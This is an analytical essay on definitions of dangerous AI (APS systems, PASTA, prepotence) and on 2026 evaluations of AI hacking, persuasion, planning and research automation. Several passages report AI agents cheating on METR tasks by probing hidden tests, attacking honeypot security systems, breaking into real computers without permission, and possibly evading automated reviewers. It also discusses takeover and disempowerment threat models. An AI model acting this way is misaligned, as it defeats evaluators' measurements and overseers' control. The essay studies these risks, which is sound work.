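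Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks "AGI" used to work well as a shared word for a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, AI systems could do one thing each, such as filtering spam, so people could use the word without caring which of those ideas they meant. By 2026, AI had met some people's definitions and fallen far short of others, and some serious people said AGI had already arrived while others said it was at least a decade away. Toner imagines a conversation in which "AGI" means an existing model with tools to one person, AI that could run civilisation to another, and a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain to a third.

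Companies can also choose a meaning that suits them. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as AI that could make $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes an "Illusion of Consensus", in which a shared term makes people think they agree about goals when they don't. It also discusses some scholars' view that disagreement about what "privacy" means is useful, because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. But a campaign to prohibit something needs a clearer definition, since people have to know what they would be prohibiting.

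People who mean roughly the same thing by "superintelligence" can want opposite policies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes three groups of experts, two of which expect fast progress and enormous capability. One of these expects the first country or company to build superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else, so it has a reason to build it before its rivals do. The other expects the builders to lose control, probably leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment, so it has a reason to stop everyone from building it. The third group expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the existing economic or geopolitical order.

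Toner suggests naming the particular milestone that worries you, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs humans to supply energy and chips. These are very close to PASTA and to Critch and Krueger's self-sufficient economy. She would still use "superintelligence" to say that AI has a long way to go, because current systems are so far from it that the term's vagueness doesn't matter yet.

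People can also act together without using the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence". In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from "AI", the only term it used for the technology. Many researchers who disagreed about how extinction might happen also signed it.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, tries to keep the term "AGI" and give it a meaning that relates to danger. He sees two problems with calling AI "human-level". People differ enormously in what they can do, and a machine may be far ahead of them at one task and far behind at another. He still wants names for levels of capability, "even if they are reductive", because some levels matter so much for society.

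Aguirre therefore takes the letters of AGI to stand for three separate properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (a broad and adaptable range of tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Existing systems might have one or two of these. A chess program is highly competent but narrow, and a chatbot is general but needs someone to supervise it. Full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts. He stresses that this is a very high threshold, which no individual person meets. For weaker systems he uses the terms "human-competitive" and "expert-competitive" general-purpose AI.

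He thinks the danger comes from the "triple-intersection" of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants developers who combine all three to face strict liability for any harm, and those who build more limited and controllable systems to have legal protection. He would have companies build "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as people keep control of it. His definition of AGI is more useful to a regulator than a score out of 100 because it suggests how to make a system safer, by reducing its autonomy, generality or intelligence.

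Aguirre's definition overlaps a good deal with Carlsmith's. Autonomy partly covers agentic planning, and intelligence partly covers advanced capability. The main difference is that Aguirre requires generality, while Carlsmith requires strategic awareness. A full AGI that could run a company and plan complex projects on its own would almost certainly be an APS system. But an AI that excelled only at hacking and persuasion, and understood what power would let it do, could be an APS system without being a full AGI.

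Aguirre thinks people could govern the risks from Tool AI, as they do with other powerful technologies. That is plausible if people can switch the system off, but less so if limiting generality is the only safeguard, since an autonomous system that could only design and release pathogens would be outside the triple-intersection and could still kill a great many people.

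## Whether the definitions assume what they should prove

Defining a kind of AI by what would make it dangerous may assume the danger instead of showing that it exists. Prepotent AI is the clearest case. Humanity couldn't stop a prepotent system, but this is true by definition, so it isn't evidence that people will ever lose control of a machine.

### Loss of control by definition

Such a definition can still be useful. A fatal dose of a drug kills by definition, but doctors can ask how large a fatal dose is and whether a patient has taken one. The equivalent questions about prepotence are whether anyone could build such a system and whether anyone will. Critch and Krueger give separate reasons for thinking someone could. They don't predict that anyone will, and they warn readers not to take their reasoning as a forecast of the catastrophes they describe.

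"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" quotes two early warnings about machines that people can't control. In 1951 the computer scientist Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", so at some stage we should expect them to take control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that if we use a machine that acts too fast for us to interfere, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. Turing made a forecast, which will be wrong if machines never become that capable, while Wiener gave advice that is good even if nobody ever builds such a machine. By itself, the definition of prepotence supports only advice like Wiener's.

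The definition misleads when people treat "prepotent AI" as a technical name for very advanced AI. The claim that prepotent AI would leave humanity unable to intervene then sounds like a discovery about advanced AI, though it only repeats the definition. Critch and Krueger are more careful about extinction. Their definition of prepotence doesn't mention human survival, so they need the human fragility argument to get from prepotence to extinction, and readers can examine and reject that argument.

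Carlsmith objects to the term "transformative AI" because the transformation is "the result, not the cause", and this objection applies to prepotence too. In a footnote, he considers dropping words like "agency" and "objectives" and talking directly about AI systems that end up causing a catastrophe. He says this is possible but would raise the question of why we should expect AI to behave that way. He thinks instrumental convergence is the best answer when the catastrophe involves AI seeking power.

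The definition of PASTA is less circular. PASTA would by definition end the shortage of human researchers, but how much faster science would then advance is an open question, and the definition doesn't imply danger.

### What planning and awareness build in

Carlsmith says openly that he chose the planning and awareness conditions to identify the kind of thinking to which arguments about the usefulness of power apply. Very little follows from the definition alone, though a critic could call it rigged. In his replies to Ben Garfinkel's review of the report, which appear in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Carlsmith writes that planners with strategic awareness are "by (intentional) definition" in a position to notice incentives to gain power and respond to them. A bank cashier is also in a position to notice an opportunity to steal, but most cashiers don't steal.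 An APS system has by definition the knowledge it would need to seek power, but the argument about alignment still has to establish that it would have a motive to do so.

Garfinkel found the three-part definition inelegant and suggested defining an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant, lasting power over its users. This is neater but more circular, because a system can accurately predict this only if such actions exist. Carlsmith had tied his capability condition to today's world partly to avoid assuming that such actions would exist, since everyone else may have much better defences by the time anyone builds APS systems. He also pointed out that Garfinkel's definition would cover a system that can work out plans but doesn't use them to pursue anything.

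### What a change of definition does to the numbers

Carlsmith gave APS systems a 65% chance of becoming feasible by 2070. If they do, he put the chance of catastrophe at about 8%, the product of his credences for the other five premises. Fewer systems would meet a stricter capability threshold, but those that did would be more dangerous on average. The second row of this table uses invented numbers to show how the overall chance of catastrophe could stay the same.

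| Kind of system | Chance that it appears | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad class, such as APS systems | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.052 |
| Narrower class | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.052 |
| Whatever causes the catastrophe | 0.052 | 1.00 | 0.052 |

Of 1,000 equally likely hypothetical futures, the broad class appears in 650, and 52 of those end in catastrophe. The narrower class appears in only 260, but if these include the same 52 catastrophes, the chance of catastrophe when the class appears rises from 8% to 20%. The chance is 100% in the last row because its definition is completely circular, so all of the uncertainty is about whether such a system will appear.

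The total stays the same only if systems in the narrower class cause all 52 catastrophes. If weaker systems cause 12 of them, the narrower class accounts for 40, and its total falls to 4%. The overall risk is unchanged, because the other 12 catastrophes still happen. A forecaster who adopts a stricter definition has to estimate separately what the excluded systems might do. Mixing the rows, by multiplying 0.65 from the broad class by 0.20 from the narrower one, gives 13%, two and a half times the correct total of 5.2%.

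A circular definition can't make a catastrophe more likely, but it can hide the assumptions that make an estimate of its probability high. Carlsmith's definition leaves most of those assumptions to his later premises, where people can argue about them. The definition of prepotence puts more of them into the question of whether prepotent AI will exist, and Critch and Krueger don't estimate how likely that is.

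### Garfinkel on planning and objectives

A definition can avoid circularity and still pick out the wrong feature. Garfinkel thought "APS systems" was a large improvement on terms like "AGI", but he wasn't sure why the definition included planning. He thinks of planning as a way for a system to improve its behaviour by simulating what would happen instead of trying things out. In principle, a system with enough experience could learn to do anything a planner can. A chess program that plays enough games will learn to protect its queen even if it never looks ahead. If power is useful in the way a queen is useful, a system might learn to seek power without planning, and Carlsmith's definition would exclude that system.

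Garfinkel suggests that planning matters because it can hide mistakes. He imagines a Bond villain who has to learn to take over the world by trial and error, the way people learn to ride a bicycle. Someone would notice his early attempts and stop him. An AI system that made its early attempts in an internal simulation nobody could interpret might give no such warning.

Carlsmith replied that he and Garfinkel were using "planning" differently. He isn't concerned with how a system acquired its behaviour. A system that learned entirely from real experience could still come out of training able to plan, and it might then plan something its trainers had never rewarded. He also doubts that habits could replace planning in very unfamiliar situations, such as having to build a car quickly on a new planet from whatever materials are there. Carlsmith's account seems to explain better why planning is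 dangerous, though Garfinkel's explains why it might also be hard to detect.

Another disagreement was about whether planning would appear without anyone intending it. Garfinkel thought the most relevant evidence would be models that perform dramatically better when they have more time to think. Reasoning models have since provided some evidence of that kind, because they often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer.

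Garfinkel was more worried about the word "objectives", because it makes people imagine something active and single-minded. A couch potato who considers going to the gym and decides to stay in is also a strategically aware planner, and nobody thinks that a slight change to this person's desires would produce an attempt at world domination. But if you think of the couch potato as a bundle of objectives, each pushing as hard as it can, then making such a person sounds like strapping thousands of rockets to an object and hoping it stays still.

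Carlsmith agreed that couch potatoes meet the planning and awareness conditions. He added that most of them would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so they do seek power when it takes little enough effort. It is harder to know whether anyone can build a couch potato that is also better than every human at science, hacking and political strategy. A system with that much ability might be able to gain many kinds of power with little effort. But Carlsmith conceded that some excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes, which makes it easier to imagine improving a system's scientific ability without making it much more likely to seek power.

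Garfinkel also described a system that is misaligned without seeking power. Its trainers penalise violence in many situations, but they have only one fire exit to use when teaching it to avoid fire exits. In a new building, it remains non-violent but uses a fire exit. This looks like a counterexample to Carlsmith's claim that misaligned behaviour by APS systems would by default come with misaligned power-seeking in some circumstances. Carlsmith accepted that he needed to be clearer on this point. An objective mostly about rules for how to act may not give a system the same reasons to seek power as an objective about what the world should be like.

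If that is right, developers might be able to train AI to reject harmful power-seeking even when they get other things wrong. Carlsmith called this one of his main sources of optimism. But it is hard to specify what the AI should reject. A system that has learned not to murder people might freeze them instead, and a rule against gaining any kind of power would also stop it from learning useful information.

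### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad argues that agents may find power useful without pursuing it to the point of disempowering humanity. Misalignment could make them go that far, but he says it would have to be severe. A system might care far too little about humans losing power (he calls this "catastrophic underweighting"), or care so much about some other goal that achieving it could outweigh any harm to humanity ("rapid swamping"). The examples of misalignment researchers usually give are much milder. In one, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes learns to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent learns to collect keys but ignores the chests they open.

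Thorstad argues that more capable systems are less likely to make such mistakes, because they understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the right answer in a conversation, but it is weak evidence against Carlsmith's concern, which is about systems that know what their trainers want to hear and have other objectives. It does count against the older picture of a machine that takes an instruction literally because it doesn't understand what was meant.

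Some researchers have tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. Thorstad focuses on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents that receive rewards for reaching different states. In a simplified case, an agent can shut down, which leads to one state, or stay on and choose any of three others, where it will remain. Shuffling the values of the four states at random makes shutting down the best option only a quarter of the time. With 99 other states instead of three, that falls to 1%. Most ways of assigning the values therefore favour staying on.

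Thorstad replies by expanding shutdown into many states. Suppose the agent can enter "Dreamland", a set of 100 connected states that it can never leave, and does something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If there are still only three states outside, the same shuffling would put the best state in Dreamland about 97% of the time. Either developers can make AI safe by giving it access to Dreamland, or an intelligent agent would see that the 100 states are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for the latter answer, but anyone who gives it can no longer count states to predict what an agent will do.

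He also objects that training doesn't shuffle an agent's values. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to shuffle the values but doesn't make him more dangerous. Garfinkel had made a similar point with a toy car. Almost everything the car could do requires it to start its engine, but if trainers penalise it for starting, it will learn to stay off. Giving it thousands of extra speeds wouldn't make that harder to learn.

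Tarsney, responding to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, accepts part of this. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. Power is hard to compare without knowing an agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. An agent that would be happy with all but one outcome should take the first option, which is certain to satisfy it, while the second has only a 5/6 chance of doing so. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

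Tarsney defends the worry about power-seeking differently, arguing that if someone is about to deploy the first superintelligent agent, even a 50% chance that it will seek power is more than enough reason for concern. An agent might dislike power for its own sake, but if you know nothing about its preferences, it is equally likely to enjoy having power.

Thorstad's criticism seems right about what the theorems establish, and Tarsney's reply depends on how little we know about the goals that training produces. Neither shows what those goals will be. The APS definition doesn't either, because it requires a system to have objectives without specifying any.

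These objections apply directly to APS systems. They apply to PASTA only where Karnofsky adds that such systems might develop dangerous objectives. Even if he is wrong about that, his concern about people misusing obedient systems would still apply. The objections mostly don't affect prepotence, because its definition doesn't require an agent.

### Danger without an agent

Garfinkel also questioned what counts as one system. Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks includes engineering, but large engineering projects combine the work of many people. Thousands of people with different skills, using many pieces of software, developed the International Space Station. Garfinkel thought automated engineering would probably also have many distinct parts. He suggested that Carlsmith focus on more unified systems and perhaps exclude loose networks of thousands of models from the definition.

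Whether a system is a single large model or a network of models affects where people should look for problems. In a single model, they would worry about what its training rewarded and whether anyone can interpret it. In a network, the danger might come from how people connected the models, and a company or government might be a better comparison than a human mind. Carlsmith accepted much of this. He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that you would often mispredict it if you treated it as a very big person. He was reluctant to exclude networks because he didn't want people to assume that a modular system would have none of the problems he described. Its parts might do much of the difficult thinking and be hard to understand.

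Eric Drexler goes further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task. Together they could provide superhuman abilities in every field, including AI research, without anyone building a single agent with broad goals of its own. Carlsmith wrote parts of his definition in response to Drexler, and he takes the possibility seriously. Developers might avoid building systems that plan because such systems are risky or might deserve moral concern. He even says that APS systems might not be very important.

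Drexler's view therefore challenges Carlsmith's premise that people will have strong incentives to build APS systems. It doesn't challenge PASTA, because a collection of services that automated all of research would be PASTA. The services could also be prepotent, since Critch and Krueger count any collection of automated decision-makers as an AI system.

A person can do the planning even if no AI system does. A dictator might use AI that is very good at hacking and propaganda but has no objectives, and decide for himself when to attack and when to hide. Carlsmith's definition doesn't cover this combination, because he counts organisations made up mainly of people as human. PASTA covers it if the AI can do all the research. It is less clear whether the combination would be prepotent, because humanity includes the dictator, and he would stop if everyone agreed to stop.

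Critch's agent-agnostic processes raise a different problem, because they may have no planner. Roughly, a process is agent-agnostic if it doesn't depend on which people or machines carry it out, and robust if it continues when some of them stop. Persuading one customer to leave her money in the bank won't stop a bank run, for example, because the others will keep withdrawing theirs. Competition between automated companies could work the same way. If one company made its software more cautious, its rivals might take its customers.

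In an early version of this idea, Critch and Krueger (2020) ask readers to imagine that in ten years half of all people can think a thousand times faster. This might be wonderful, but the industries that sped up most might also be the ones that pollute most, or people might use their new abilities to fight over power. AI that did exactly what its users wanted could destabilise society in a similar way, and the APS definition is little help in finding this danger. PASTA could speed up the process, but its definition doesn't describe it. The definition of prepotence covers the process only if people couldn't stop it even if they agreed to.

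*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Krueger and others, describes a slower process. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of those roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, who will also have less power to make them do so. This could happen through many small, sensible decisions, without any AI system trying to take control.

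Garfinkel had asked about a similar scenario, in which power-seeking systems take away a little human influence each year. Carlsmith thought this could happen but was more optimistic that people would notice a slow loss and coordinate to prevent it. He gave more weight to a takeover by a group of AI systems, or to a period of perhaps less than five years in which misaligned systems gained power worldwide without a common plan. He also acknowledged that an AI economy might outgrow human institutions without damaging anything. Such an economy would not meet his fourth premise, which requires enormous damage, but people could still end up with very little influence over the future.

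People may notice a slow loss of control and still be unable to reverse it, especially if any country or company that acted alone would fall behind. But the argument for gradual disempowerment can be circular too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing over decisions isn't enough to make disempowerment permanent. People might keep the right to overrule AI systems or the ability to replace them. Someone who predicts a permanent loss of control has to explain why those options would disappear, just as someone who predicts prepotent AI has to explain why nobody could stop it.

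## Whether anyone can tell when a system qualifies

In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems were "some combination of non-agentic-planning and strategically unaware", so nobody needed a careful test to see that they weren't APS systems. By late 2026 it was no longer obvious that existing systems didn't qualify. Companies were selling language models that used tools and worked through long tasks on their own, and in several incidents that year such agents broke into real organisations' computers without permission.

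Nobody designed the available tests around the definitions of APS systems, PASTA or prepotent AI. In September, for example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to find out whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Such results can still bear on the definitions, but they need some interpretation. Many of the figures also come from the companies that make the models.

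### Advanced capability: hacking

Hacking is on Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks, so a system that automated it and outdid the best human hackers would have advanced capability.

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which describes tests of a model from Anthropic. In some tests, the model had to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

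Exercises like these test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from AISI, reported that a newer version had taken over the network in six of ten attempts. The newer version also took over a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

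The model completed these attacks without step-by-step guidance, which is good evidence of automation. But AISI had told it to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. This matters for Carlsmith's condition because a hacker who can only break into small, neglected networks has much less power than one who can break into a bank.

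The tests also don't compare the model with the best humans. Twenty hours is an estimate of how much work the attack involves, and a team of expert hackers might well succeed more often than six times in ten. The shorter exercises have become too easy to settle the question. In the May tests, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest, each of which AISI expects to take a human expert more than eight hours, even with a fairly low limit on how much text the model could read and write. Without the limit, AISI says, success rates are so high that it can't calculate the length of task the models can handle. A perfect score doesn't show whether a model is better than an expert who could also complete every task.

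On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was at that level, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

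In expert-led assessments, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user complete control. In a separate test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs code in web browsers, Astra found and used two undisclosed ones.

OpenAI reported these results itself, and they describe Astra with fewer restrictions than most users would face. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and limited access to its hacking abilities, which is some reason to believe the results, since they went against its own interests. But hardened software is easier to attack than a defended organisation, where staff can notice an intruder and respond. The Critical level also doesn't require a model to outperform people.

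### Advanced capability: persuasion

Persuasion is also on Carlsmith's list, and researchers have compared AI directly with human experts at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

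The strongest human opponents were 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still shifted people's ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The coached debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI average.

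The AI was also better at changing people's behaviour. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached group disappeared. This doesn't matter much for Carlsmith's condition, because persuading people by giving them more information is still persuasion. But it suggests that the result might not apply to a speech or a face-to-face negotiation. Changing a stranger's opinion of a policy also brings much less power than persuading a general to change sides.

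On a literal reading, existing models meet Carlsmith's condition. It requires only one set of powerful tasks, he lists persuasion among them, and the AI beat some of the best debaters in the world. But he wanted to identify systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously, and text conversations may be too small a part of persuasion to show that a system is one of them. The hacking results weaken this objection but don't remove it.

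The condition is also easier to meet if "today's world" means the world of 2021, when defenders had no similar models to help them find flaws first.

### Agentic planning: tasks that take hours

An APS system has to both plan and have advanced capability. Planning alone is easy to find, since game-playing programs already counted as agentic planners in 2021. The simulated attacks are evidence of both planning and advanced capability, because a 32-step attack is hard to complete without working out which steps lead to which others.

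METR explains a more general measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

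A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish much faster. The model succeeds in about half of its attempts at such tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

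Long horizons are good evidence of planning because of what METR counts as a long task. A typical one resembles repairing a complicated program in which each fix exposes another problem. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A model that often succeeds at long tasks behaves much as Carlsmith would expect a planner to, which is his standard for planning.

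In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested three families of models on hard problems based on a recent international planning competition. They found that language models can now plan, contrary to the once common claim that they couldn't plan at all. However, the test measures whether models can produce plans, and Carlsmith excludes systems that only do that. METR's tasks are better evidence for his purposes because the model also has to carry out the plan and deal with what goes wrong.

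The main weakness of time horizons is that they are measured on unusually tidy work. METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can mark automatically, most of them in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR's tasks have also become too short for the best models. When it added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

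Cheating also makes a system's capabilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted the source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts.

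Cheating makes the horizon a less useful measure of skill, but it is good evidence of planning, because the model found an indirect way to get a high score and took several steps to carry it out.

None of this shows how reliably an AI agent can plan over weeks or months, but Carlsmith sets no minimum length or success rate for planning. He also accepts systems that plan only after someone gives them a task. The best agents of 2026 therefore very probably meet his planning condition.

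### Strategic awareness: using what a model knows

Strategic awareness is harder to test. Language models can now give detailed answers to Carlsmith's two questions, about having more computing power and about resisting shutdown, but this shows only that they have the knowledge. To count as strategically aware, they must also use that knowledge when they plan.

An AI agent given a long calculation that it could finish sooner with a second computer might explain, when asked, why more computing power is useful, yet never consider the second computer while planning. A better test than asking would be to run the task twice, once when the second computer would help and once when it wouldn't. If the agent's plans changed because of that difference, it would be using its knowledge of power to plan.

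An agent might also consider using the extra computer but leave it alone because it doesn't have permission. It would still have strategic awareness, which doesn't require a system to seek power. So perfect behavior in a test can't show that a model lacks strategic awareness.

Researchers more often study situational awareness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses the term for a system's knowledge that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or in use. The review treats this knowledge as a precondition in the argument for catastrophe and discusses it alongside Carlsmith's strategic awareness. Evaluation awareness is the related ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers can test for it by showing a model a conversation and asking whether it comes from an evaluation.

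These abilities overlap with strategic awareness but differ from it. A system that doesn't know it is a computer program can hardly work out what would happen if someone switched it off. But recognising a test requires very little understanding of power, so a high score for evaluation awareness is weak evidence of strategic awareness. A high score would also make other tests harder to trust, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently during it.

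Cheating gives better evidence, because the model has to act on what it knows. When GPT-5.6 Sol uncovered a hidden set of tests, it used its understanding of how METR would mark its work. OpenAI also tested for cheating after its agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking exercises and set up "honeypots" to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

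OpenAI also tested what Astra would do after an automated reviewer refused to approve one of its actions. Astra could stop, look for a safer method, try a similar command again, or exploit a badly configured setting to avoid the reviewer. It never tried to get around the reviewer.

OpenAI interprets these results as good alignment, which may be right. But Astra might also have recognised the honeypots as tests, or not seen how attacking the security systems would help. Zero attempts is consistent with all three explanations, which have very different implications for strategic awareness. Reading the model's written reasoning might help to tell them apart, if it faithfully records why the model acted as it did.

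GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour shows that it could plan to gain unauthorised access when this would help it get a good result. Such access is a very local kind of power, while Carlsmith's broader condition concerns power over people and the real-world environment. An agent could be very good at exploiting its test environment and still have little idea how to use that skill to gain more influence in the world.

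Even so, Carlsmith's reason for excluding language models has become much weaker. The reason was that they might contain knowledge about power without using it to plan. In a modern agent, the same model often supplies the knowledge and makes the plan, so it would be surprising if the plans never drew on its knowledge of money, computers or the people who supervise it.

It is therefore reasonable to think the best agents of late 2026 are weak APS systems, but nobody can show it from these tests. The strongest results also come from different models. The best independent hacking results are for Mythos Preview, the persuasion study used other models, and the evidence about cheating comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. A single system has to meet all three conditions, so combining the best results of several models could exaggerate what any one of them can do.

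If some existing systems do qualify, this says less about danger than it might seem to, because Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar.

### PASTA: how much research still needs people

PASTA is easier to rule out, because it has to do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. If only people can do a few of the essential tasks, PASTA doesn't exist yet. Most of the evidence concerns AI research, which is a small part of science but the part that Karnofsky's feedback loop depends on most.

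Some of the most striking figures come from AI developers' reports about themselves. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said people still set its research priorities, so by its own description the system isn't PASTA.

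In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's figures in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation is risky because some kinds of research may be much harder to automate than others. If the easiest work is automated first, the automated share of research can grow quickly at first and then more slowly as it nears the last few per cent, which matter most for a runaway loop.

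In November, OpenAI gave more detailed figures, also self-reported, which iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

Success depended heavily on the type of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building the environments in which models train and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

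iXBT also reports a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's people, or 30% of its computing power. That makes the agents extremely valuable, but a team whose agents could do all the human work could manage without any of its people. OpenAI's staff also said that the main ideas behind Astra still came mostly from humans, although one researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas.

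These numbers are much lower than you would expect from METR's time horizons. The best models have an even chance of completing METR tasks that take many hours, while OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its staff actually give them. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap is large and growing because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He points out that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could handle with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts predicted.

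Part of the gap could come from how each organisation measures time. METR's testers were new to each task, so they probably took longer than someone who already knew the project. OpenAI's staff may also have given their agents harder work as the agents improved, which would make progress look slower than it was. But Naam is right that success on a benchmark is a poor substitute for doing the job, which is what PASTA requires.

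METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most thorough outside evidence. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration.

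This estimate is less firm than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how you analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if you include models from other companies. Most of the benchmarks have clear answers, so they may not reflect messier work. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed it to protect confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

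Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal polls and interviews, those who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express reports. They may be exaggerating, but the two figures could also both be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, research as a whole would go about twice as fast:

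1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

In that case, the remaining 45% would keep progress from going much faster. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it wasn't confident. Its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

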